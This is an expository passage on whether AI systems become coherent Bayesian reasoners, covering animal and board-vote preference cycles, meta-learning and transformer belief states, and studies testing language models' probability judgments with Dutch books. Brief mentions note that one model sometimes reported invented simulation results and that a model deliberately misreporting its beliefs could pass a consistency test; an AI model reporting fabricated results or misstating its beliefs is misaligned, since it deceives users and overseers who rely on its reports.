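When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal survives best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. The cycle makes sense if each pair of places remains available all winter. If C is also available, the animal can feed safely at A for now, because C would quickly restore its reserves if they ran low. B would restore them much more slowly, so if B is the only alternative to A, the animal has to start building reserves earlier.

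The animal consistently pursues survival and loses nothing by choosing this way. An observer who describes the options only as three places will record a cycle, but "A with C available later" is a different prospect from "A with B available later". The model therefore shows more about how easily a test can mistake a good policy for an incoherent one than about the limits of coherence.

Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that humans violate the axioms in many ways, while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. This seems to count against the forecast, since more capable AI systems might become less coherent if greater intelligence brings more violations. The suggested explanation, which Bales also applies to AI systems, is that finer distinctions leave more room for inconsistency.

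Humans may appear less consistent than other animals partly because the tests leave out some of what people care about. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. Adding a second apple changes his choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard rule of consistency. The guest fails only if the tester ignores his manners, whereas a hungry animal takes an apple both times and passes. Some other organisms do fail such tests, since researchers have found that an added option can reverse their choices.

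### Boards that vote in circles

Companies compete hard, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Bales points out that such a board can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do.

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Hull | Leeds | Derby |
| Bob | Leeds | Derby | Hull |
| Carol | Derby | Hull | Leeds |

On a company's three-person board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol in favour of Leeds over Derby, Bob and Carol outvote Alice in favour of Derby over Hull, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob in favour of Hull over Leeds. If the company starts with an option on the Derby site and each majority is willing to pay £10,000 in legal fees for the switch it favours, the board could vote to move to Leeds, then to Hull, then back to Derby, and be £30,000 poorer.

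A chair could exploit the cycle without taking any money. If the board votes between two sites and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants Hull can therefore get it by holding the vote between Leeds and Derby first.

Bales infers that such cycles either do little harm in practice or bring benefits that outweigh the harm. He makes a similar point about democracies, where successive governments can reverse one another's choices, and he presents both cases as only suggestive. Boards can also guard against cycles by refusing to reopen a settled question, much as Thornley's agents refuse options worse than ones they have already turned down. And competition can replace majority voting only if some companies try another method and do better with it. The survival of majority voting shows that an agent can compete successfully without a guarantee of coherence,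 but it doesn't show how often boards cycle or how much harm this does them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Developers can train an AI system on tasks in which inconsistent choices lose money, much as Chu and Chu did with their participants, but they can run those tasks millions of times and install the improved version everywhere at once. A shopper has to learn from her own losses, and what she learns doesn't reach other shoppers. Developers can also look for inconsistencies before they cause losses, by offering identical copies of a system the same choice in different words. Persistent inconsistency among households is therefore weak evidence that inconsistency would persist in an AI system whose developers tried to remove it.

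If developers don't try to remove incoherence, the auctions that Loomes and colleagues ran may be a better guide. Participants had money at stake and plenty of practice, but their preference reversals persisted because nothing made them costly. Training that scores an agent on one task at a time could leave similar inconsistencies in place. Copies of an AI system may also share a flaw that a single scheme could exploit, whereas each household in the shopping data would require a separate scheme.

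AI agents may not learn as quickly as people do. Chu and Chu's participants needed only two or three losses to learn, probably because they understood what had happened and could apply the lesson to new bets. A neural network may need many more examples, and may learn to avoid only the particular trades it was trained on. Animals are an even weaker comparison, because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, while developers select AI systems for useful work.

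The AI systems most like the boards are those made up of several agents. If three agents with different aims choose a plan by majority vote, the group's preferences can form the same cycle as those of Alice, Bob and Carol, no matter how coherent training has made each agent. A developer who wanted the group to be coherent would have to test and train it as a whole, or give the final decision to a single agent.

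## Networks trained on prediction that come to resemble Bayesian reasoners

A neural network starts training with random parameters and without Bayes' theorem built in. It can still learn to give nearly the same answers as the theorem, because those answers have the lowest possible log loss, or average surprisal. This route to coherent beliefs requires only a large supply of prediction problems and a network that can learn from them. It doesn't depend on bookmakers or rivals.

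### Why Bayesian answers have the lowest loss

Suppose a researcher trains a network on millions of sequences of eleven coin tosses. Each sequence comes from a new coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The network gives a probability of heads before each toss but never receives the coin's true chance of heads.

If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, then eleven tosses are equally likely to produce any number of heads from 0 to 11, so each number has probability 1/12. Eight heads can fall in 165 equally likely orders, and seven heads in 330. The probability of tossing seven heads and three tails in a particular order and then another head is therefore 1/12 × 1/165 = 1/1,980. The probability of the same ten tosses and then a tail is 1/12 × 1/330 = 1/3,960. After those ten tosses, a head is twice as likely as a tail, so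 its probability is 2/3, or 8/12.

A Bayesian who starts out thinking every chance of heads is equally likely also arrives at 8/12. In general, her answer is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). Statisticians call this the posterior predictive probability. It is the average chance of heads across all possible coins, weighted by her credence in each after the tosses so far.

A network that assigns heads a probability of 8/12 here has an average surprisal of 0.6365 on the next toss, compared with 0.6391 for one that assigns 0.7, the share of heads so far. The gap is much wider after a single head, when the share of heads so far is 1. A network that then predicted heads with certainty would have infinite surprisal whenever the next toss was tails, which happens in a third of these sequences.

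Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, give the general formula. If the training sequences come from the process that the Bayesian assumes, then

expected extra loss = Σₜ E[KL(bₜ ‖ qₜ)]

Here bₜ is the Bayesian's prediction at step t and qₜ is the network's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra surprisal from predicting with qₜ when outcomes follow bₜ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictions are identical. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore give the Bayesian prediction after every history that can occur in training. This is true even for tasks where nobody knows how to calculate the Bayesian answer.

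Training puts little pressure on a network to correct small errors, because the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Answering 0.7 instead of 8/12 adds only 0.0026 to the expected loss, so a network can remain slightly incoherent.

### Networks that learn how to learn

This kind of training, on many tasks that each require some learning, is called meta-learning. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks whose best strategies were known. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin example. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and training rewarded its winnings instead of its predictions.

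After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like Bayesian agents on every task. Separate training runs that began with different random parameters converged on the same behaviour. The slot machine results extend the finding from belief to choice, since a player does best by weighing possible immediate winnings against information that could improve later plays.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with those of the Bayesian agents. A Bayesian coin predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. The researchers could translate the networks' internal states into the Bayesian ones with little error. Translation in the other direction was sometimes less accurate, probably because the networks also kept irrelevant details, such as the order of the tosses.

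These tasks were small and simple. As Mikulik and colleagues point out, the result holds only if the network can carry out the best strategy and training finds it, and either condition may fail in harder settings.

### Belief states inside transformers

Later experiments looked inside transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Suppose a text keeps repeating a 0, a 1, and then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the pattern can work out where they are from the digits that follow.

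| Digits seen so far | What the last digit could be | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1/2 |
| 1 | The fixed 1 (2/3) or the random digit (1/3) | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | The random digit (1/2) or the fixed 0 (1/2) | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | The random digit (certain) | 1 |

The reader gives the next digit the same probability in the first and third rows but holds different beliefs about the position. After "1, 0", one more digit will reveal the position for certain, but at the start it won't. A reader who remembered only the probability of the next digit would lose this information. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does.

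In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this pattern as an illustration, then trained transformers on two harder ones. In the first, a hidden process with three states produced the letters A, B and C. The researchers calculated the correct Bayesian belief after each sequence and plotted it as a point in a triangle, where the points formed a fractal. They then looked for a linear formula to convert the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, into these points.

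The fitted formula reproduced the fractal, and it also worked on the 80% of the data held back from the fitting. Shuffling the beliefs so that each went with the wrong sequence made the pattern disappear, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting method.

In the second process, many different belief states gave the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Training to predict the next symbol had led the network to keep information that it would need only for predicting later symbols.

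These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols, far fewer than in human language. The experiment showed that the beliefs are present in the activations, but it didn't identify a mechanism inside the network that updates them by Bayes' theorem.

A larger world would have too many combinations to track, as in the factory whose machines may be working or broken. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how networks handle this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five three-state processes side by side and showed a transformer only one combined symbol at each step. Credences about every combination of states require 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but separate credences about each process require only 5 × 2 = 10. Tracking the processes separately loses no information if beliefs about them remain independent after each symbol is seen. In that case, about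 11 dimensions captured nearly all the variation in the network's activations.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which linked beliefs about the five processes and made separate tracking less accurate. The networks still learned to track the processes separately. With heavy noise, they later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy, but with light noise they kept the lower-dimensional, separate representation throughout training. Treating the processes as independent still gives coherent probabilities at any one moment, but a network that drops the links after each symbol isn't conditionalizing correctly on what it has seen.

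Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for large language models, but researchers can test whether the models' internal credences are coherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate how far the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P" and calculated how much these estimates would have to change to be coherent.

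The typical change was small, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 across three subjects, but exact coherence was uncommon. The test covered pairs of statements, so larger sets might fit together less well. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled examples, so some of the consistency may come from the probes instead of the language models. The estimates have some connection with behaviour. Among statements with similar probabilities, those less secure in light of the model's other beliefs generally shifted more when someone challenged them in conversation, a pattern found in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

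### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given "sea, mer; bread, pain; milk," it will probably continue with "lait". Researchers call this in-context learning, and in 2022 Xie and colleagues explained it as implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, predicting the rest of a document requires a model to infer what kind of document it is. A list of examples works like the start of a document, so the model infers the hidden task (here, translation into French) and predicts accordingly.

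Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this explanation using the martingale property, which requires current credences to equal the expected value of later ones. They showed models 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. Tosses that a model generates itself contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions.

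Falck and colleagues concluded from their tests of language models that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. When the models generated 25 coin tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a simple medical version written in words.

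They describe a practical risk for a drug company that has results for half the patients in a trial, uses a language model to fill in the rest, and then decides whether to continue. The order of the patients is irrelevant, but a model that fails the test may forecast a different result depending on which missing patient it fills in first.

Chlon and colleagues accept that the models aren't exactly Bayesian, but measure how much loss the deviations cause. They gave two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model 256 coin tosses and compared the next prediction with a Bayesian's. To rule out infinite losses, they first blended each prediction with a small share of 50–50. The extra loss was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. For comparison, predicting a fair coin toss at 50–50 gives a loss of 1 bit. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the share of heads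 so far, especially after only a few tosses.

A small loss doesn't guarantee a small inconsistency. Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on how much a model's predictions can vary with the order of the same data. Their formula allows a model with an average extra loss of 0.011 bits to give predictions that differ by about 12 percentage points (root mean square) between two random orders. A bookmaker who could show the model the same tosses in both orders might profit from a gap of that size. Training on log loss may therefore leave inconsistencies that a Dutch book could exploit.

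Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two open models answer the same question repeatedly while seeing their own earlier answers. In their main illustration, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently generated answers in the prompt reduced the drift, as did further training that brought the models' early predictions closer to their later ones.

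With both training and sample answers, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of what asking directly achieved, and one model's confidence moved closer to the share of answers it got right. Developers can apparently train away some incoherence without making a model less accurate. But settled beliefs aren't necessarily accurate. Without the training or the sample answers, the same model's settled answers were right on 46% of questions from a general knowledge test, compared with 61% when the researchers asked directly.

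*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning. If a model that initially leans towards "yes" tends to become more confident in "yes" after thinking, an observer can predict the direction of the change before the reasoning begins. The paper treats this pattern as a sign that the model is entrenching its existing view.

### Training and tools for Bayesian updating

Developers can also teach Bayesian updating directly. Qiu and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the predictions of a program that applies Bayes' theorem, a method they call Bayesian teaching. In one task, the model recommended flights to a user whose preferences it had to infer from earlier choices. They found that the training improved the model's performance and that the improvement carried over to new kinds of task.

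The coin example suggests why imitating a Bayesian teacher might help. After one head, an ordinary training example contains only the result of the next toss, so the network needs many examples to learn that heads follows two thirds of the time. The teacher provides the probability of 2/3 in a single example. Both methods have the same optimum, but the teacher's examples are less noisy.

A model can also calculate Bayesian updates explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a game about classifying fictional proteins, in which each player starts with given credences, chooses experiments and updates on the results. They compared the players' credences with the correct ones. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Recent models that reasoned step by step gave exact answers when a formula existed and stayed consistent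 over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct answers in cases with no exact formula.

Unlike in the coin example, the model here reaches coherence by writing out or programming a Bayesian calculation, which it can do even if its unaided predictions are incoherent. It will be Bayesian only when it recognises that a problem calls for the calculation and has time to do it.

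### Why broadly capable agents need a world model

The results so far start from a training method, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an agent can do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things. Richens and colleagues mean a set of approximate probabilities for what will happen after each action in each situation. They prove that one could work out such a model from the choices of an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals.

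Suppose we want to know what probability a robot assigns to a stiff door opening when pushed. We give it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. We repeat the test with other thresholds. If the robot switches from blue to red at around 70, it is acting as if the door opens about 70% of the time.

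The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must not choose at random. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the extracted estimate is then at most

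√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if a result has a true probability of 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps and at most 0.01 at 10,001 steps. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it succeeds at least a fixed fraction as often as the best possible agent on long enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events, which an imperfect agent may never have learned about, and there is none for agents that pursue only immediate results.

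In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The extended theorem also covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent.

Richens and colleagues' theorem supports a limited kind of coherence without assuming any axioms of rationality. The true probabilities of everything that could happen next sum to 1, so if there are only a few possibilities and the agent's estimate of each is close to the truth, its estimates must sum to nearly 1. A broadly capable agent must therefore act on nearly coherent expectations about the effects of its actions. The theorem doesn't cover the agent's other beliefs, and it takes the agent's goals as given, so it provides no evidence that an agent's own preferences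 would be coherent. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem about one-off decisions, it also doesn't establish whether the agent stores its model internally.

### New coins, human writing and later training

The log-loss argument guarantees Bayesian answers only for the kinds of tasks used in training. Suppose someone uses the coin network where 90% of coins are fair and the other 10% are like those in training. After seven heads in ten tosses, the correct probability of another head is about 0.51, but the network outputs 0.67. Its answer is coherent but rests on the wrong starting credences. On sequences unlike any in training, such as ones a thousand tosses long, its answers might not be coherent at all, because errors on them never added to its loss.

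Language models raise a further problem, because their training data is human writing. As Levine explains, a model's average surprisal on this writing equals the KL divergence between the writing and the model's predictions, plus a term the model can't change. Training therefore pushes the model's predictions towards the probabilities of what people will write.

Suppose one newspaper always puts the chance of a recession at 70% and another always puts it at 20%. The best predictor of both newspapers continues an article from the first with "70%" and one from the second with "20%". Its probabilities about the text are coherent, but the two numbers would contradict each other if read as its own beliefs about the economy. Shai and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model must work out which user it is reading as well as what that user is likely to write next. Predicting an incoherent writer well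 requires reproducing the incoherence. If Ana usually gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, the best prediction of her next forecast includes both numbers.

Later reinforcement learning changes which answers score best. Suppose a developer gives the coin network one point whenever the side it gives the higher probability comes up. After seven heads in ten tosses, the network earns the same reward whether it puts the probability of heads at 0.67 or 0.99, so this training no longer favours the Bayesian answer of 0.67. Falck and colleagues found in their coin experiments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fitted the Bayesian pattern less well than the older GPT-3, and they suggest that training the newer models to follow instructions may be the reason.

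Some objectives produce agents that systematically depart from expected utility. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-learning procedure to produce agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity, the kind of uncertainty in Ellsberg's urn. But reinforcement learning can still produce Bayesian behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues used it to train networks on their slot machine tasks, and the networks became nearly Bayes-optimal because learning about the machines was the best way to win.

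## Tests of language models' probability judgments

A language model can predict text very well and still give probabilities that contradict one another. Researchers test for this by asking about logically related events. For example, a model's probabilities for rain and no rain should add up to 1, and its probability for heavy rain should not exceed its probability for rain. Researchers can check this without knowing whether it rains.

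*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reviews the early tests. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that probability judgments from several families of language models systematically violated the probability axioms. In 2025 Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts linked by negation, conjunction and conditional probability. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length, though the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Both teams tested only some of the rules of coherence, so a model could pass their tests and still be incoherent in other ways.

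### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar searched for every possible conflict within a set of forecasts. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, scaled so that their standard deviation was 1, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

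In one particularly incoherent case, the model's probabilities allowed these trades in tickets that pay $1:

| Next day's return | Model's probability | Bookmaker's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a ticket for 40.00 cents |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a ticket for 38.33 cents |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a ticket for 81.67 cents |

The bookmaker pays 78.33 cents and receives 81.67, a gain of 3.34 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bookmaker collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The gain is therefore certain and equals 1.11 cents per dollar staked on the three tickets.

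To find the best set of bets in each case, Andrews and Sarkar solved

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The formula gives the stakes with the highest profit in the worst outcome. It is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly when there are few outcomes.

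The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, against which a bettor could have made an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, so changes of about 0.2 percentage points would typically have made its answers coherent. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost 19.9 cents per dollar. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, partly because next-day stock returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster can do only slightly better than others. The rankings by coherence and accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

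More capable models were not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than newer and stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some models may have done less reasoning than others.

In further experiments, irrelevant remarks could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about ten times as incoherent. Remarks in which the user expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was "around 70%" had the largest effects, but even a mention of morning coffee made a significant difference. Among relevant additions, a count of past returns in each range made the forecasts more coherent, while instructions to do the counting made them less so. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of answers were identical in all five repetitions.

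Incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, so the model could evidently produce coherent probabilities for these events when asked about them together.

### Different ways of reading a probability

Researchers can ask a language model to state a probability or read one from its next-token predictions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared both methods on Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In one type of item, for example, the labels were that one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not.

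The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, those from Qwen's written answers by 0.122, and those from Qwen's first-token probabilities by 0.293. With the first-token method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The measured incoherence of the same model can therefore more than double depending on how its probabilities are obtained.

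TypeSafe says Jev was trained to make calibrated decisions, meaning that events it rates at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. But when Li and colleagues asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. A model can be well calibrated on one form of question and still give incoherent probabilities on another.

### Reasoning through a hidden cause

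The tests so far concern events that the questions name directly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) examined cases in which a model must also infer a hidden fact. One item is about whether a textile plant will close. Several news sources have made conflicting reports, and each source is either careful or careless. The law of total probability links the chance of closure to the reliability of any one source, here called the Gazette:

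P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes given careful) + P(careless) × P(closes given careless)

With the correct values, the formula gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each probability in a separate call, then compared their direct answers with those the formula gave from their other probabilities. He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

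A gap may come from the wording of a question or from a stable conflict between judgments. Suppose that under three wordings of the same question, a model's gaps are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The model is inconsistent by about 0.30 however the question is put. If the gaps are −0.30, 0 and 0.30, they average out to zero, and asking several times would solve the problem. Potash estimated the stable part as

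persistent gap = √(average of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3)

where r̄ᵢ is the average gap on item i over three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. An average of three answers still contains a third of that variance, so he subtracts it.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
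| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large conflicts, so it can exceed the average gap, as it does for DeepSeek. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from wording, while much of Gemini's persisted. The estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons. A persistent gap is clear only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, and Opus's true gap could be as large as 0.14.

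Longer reasoning didn't bring more coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they also differ from the others in developer and training. Potash therefore compared different wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

Every model was almost coherent on artificial problems that stated all the numbers. The largest gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from chains of linked claims described in words such as "usually". In every model, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable because two conflicting answers to one question can't both be right, but a user can still use it to spot some unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

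### Beliefs inferred from decisions

An agent's stated probabilities matter less if something else guides its actions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden degree of belief could explain both a model's stated probabilities and its actions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

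Each case came with 16 separate prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number z between 0 and 1 determined the chance of each decision:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

α and β could vary between prompts, but β had to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made action more likely. The researchers inferred z from a model's probability reports and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

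For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, predictions from a single stated probability improved on chance by over 90% as much as predictions from all the other answers combined.

Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeded one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. An agent maximising expected points takes the bet when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3, so the right choice is the same in all three prompts. Weaker models often needed more confidence before betting, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

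These results support attributing beliefs to the models in a practical sense, but they don't test the probability axioms. The prompts for each case concern only one event, so they can't show whether a model's probability for that event conflicts with its probability for a related one. A model that could only rank patients by risk would also do well on the ordering measure.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test of whether stated probabilities guide decisions. Suppose a doctor gives several patients a 30% chance of heart disease but treats only some of them as ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others she rated at 30%, her decisions reflect information that her stated probabilities leave out. Yamin and colleagues looked for this pattern in four medical tasks, using Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5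 at two levels of reasoning.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the researchers found that the model's decisions contained information missing from its stated probabilities. The missing information was often modest. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% or 6% for the other models. Decisions also generally moved in the right direction as stated probabilities rose, with one clear exception. The researchers made no assumption about what the models valued, so these failures don't depend on a particular view of the models' goals. However, a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass the test.

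Yamin and colleagues also tested the law of total probability. Most models were much less consistent than a conventional statistical model, and no model was best in every case. A model's decisions could agree well with its statements even when its probabilities were incoherent.

### Updating within a conversation, and internal beliefs

Filbry and colleagues, whose protein game appeared in the previous section, measured how much a model's coherence depends on having its earlier answers in context. They asked three models 30 sets of related questions about future events, first in separate chats and then in a single chat. In separate chats, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and axiom. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4.

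Their experiments on updating show that incoherence can harm performance in practice. Models that answered without reasoning played the protein game and a version of Twenty Questions, choosing what to ask or measure next. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian player did. Reasoning and code made the models' updates more accurate and narrowed this gap. Without code, Gemini identified the need for a simulation in the harder protein games but sometimes reported invented results.

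Dies and colleagues inferred credences from models' internal activity rather than from stated probabilities. These credences were mostly close to coherent, but at most 0.21% of the pairs they tested were exactly coherent. They also measured how stable a belief remains when combined with other claims that the model hasn't rejected. For example, a strong belief that Oslo is in Norway is fragile if the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Larger models did not have consistently more stable beliefs.

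### Why the findings seem to conflict

Many of the disagreements arise because the tests count different things as failures. For example, a model that adds three percentage points to every probability would give a patient with a 40% chance of illness a 43% chance of being ill and a 63% chance of being healthy. It violates the axioms in every case, and a bookmaker who sells it bets on both outcomes can gain three cents per dollar of potential payout. But it ranks patients by risk perfectly, so Smolin and Wilder's method could predict its decisions very well. If its decisions depend only on its stated probabilities, it also passes Yamin and colleagues' test.

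The result of a coherence test also depends on what counts as the agent. A model has no access to its answers from other sessions, and its reasoning may differ each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, giving a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in that reasoning. Copies of a model can therefore hold different beliefs about the same case, but a test that compares answers across sessions treats them as one agent.

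The single-conversation results are more relevant to an agent working through a long task with all its notes in view, while the separate-session results are more relevant to a service that answers thousands of users, because a customer can open two sessions and exploit any difference between the answers. Coherence within one conversation doesn't show that the model has a settled view, since a model that answered 0.6 to one question can get 0.4 for its opposite by subtraction.

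Reasoning seems to help in Filbry and colleagues' experiments but not in Potash's because the experiments made different comparisons. Filbry and colleagues turned reasoning on or off, while all of Potash's models already reasoned. A calculation can require some reasoning without benefiting from more.

A low incoherence score may also reflect overconfidence. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers when he used one question format, but the model also gave nearly everything a probability near 0 or 1, and such probabilities can be coherent even when they are wrong. When he compared formats, the model's answers conflicted about facts it hadn't learned well, such as which of two mountains was higher.

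More capable models tend to be more coherent in several of these tests, most clearly in Smolin and Wilder's. But GPT-OSS-120B beat stronger models on stock forecasts, and Dies and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. The comparisons also can't show why coherence improved, because stronger models also differ from weaker ones in their data and training.

### Training a model to be coherent

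Andrews proposes that developers reward coherence directly. A developer could generate related questions, calculate the largest guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers, and train the model to reduce it. This requires no human labels or knowledge of the actual outcomes. By de Finetti's theorem, the penalty is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. Andrews stresses that the penalty doesn't limit which coherent beliefs the model ends up with, so developers would still need other training signals.

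Dragonevskiy trained some copies of Qwen2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, only to answer factual questions. He trained others with an added penalty equal to the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. The penalty reduced the typical profit from bets on a statement and its negation from 23.7 cents per dollar to 0.3 cents. In two of the four runs, however, the model became coherent by losing accuracy. Some copies gave every claim a probability near 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but not with the facts.

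Dragonevskiy then added a squared-error penalty on claims with known answers. Over ten new runs, the typical profit fell to 0.0015. Factual accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for copies trained on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The method worked less reliably on a 7-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell to 51% in one of four runs.

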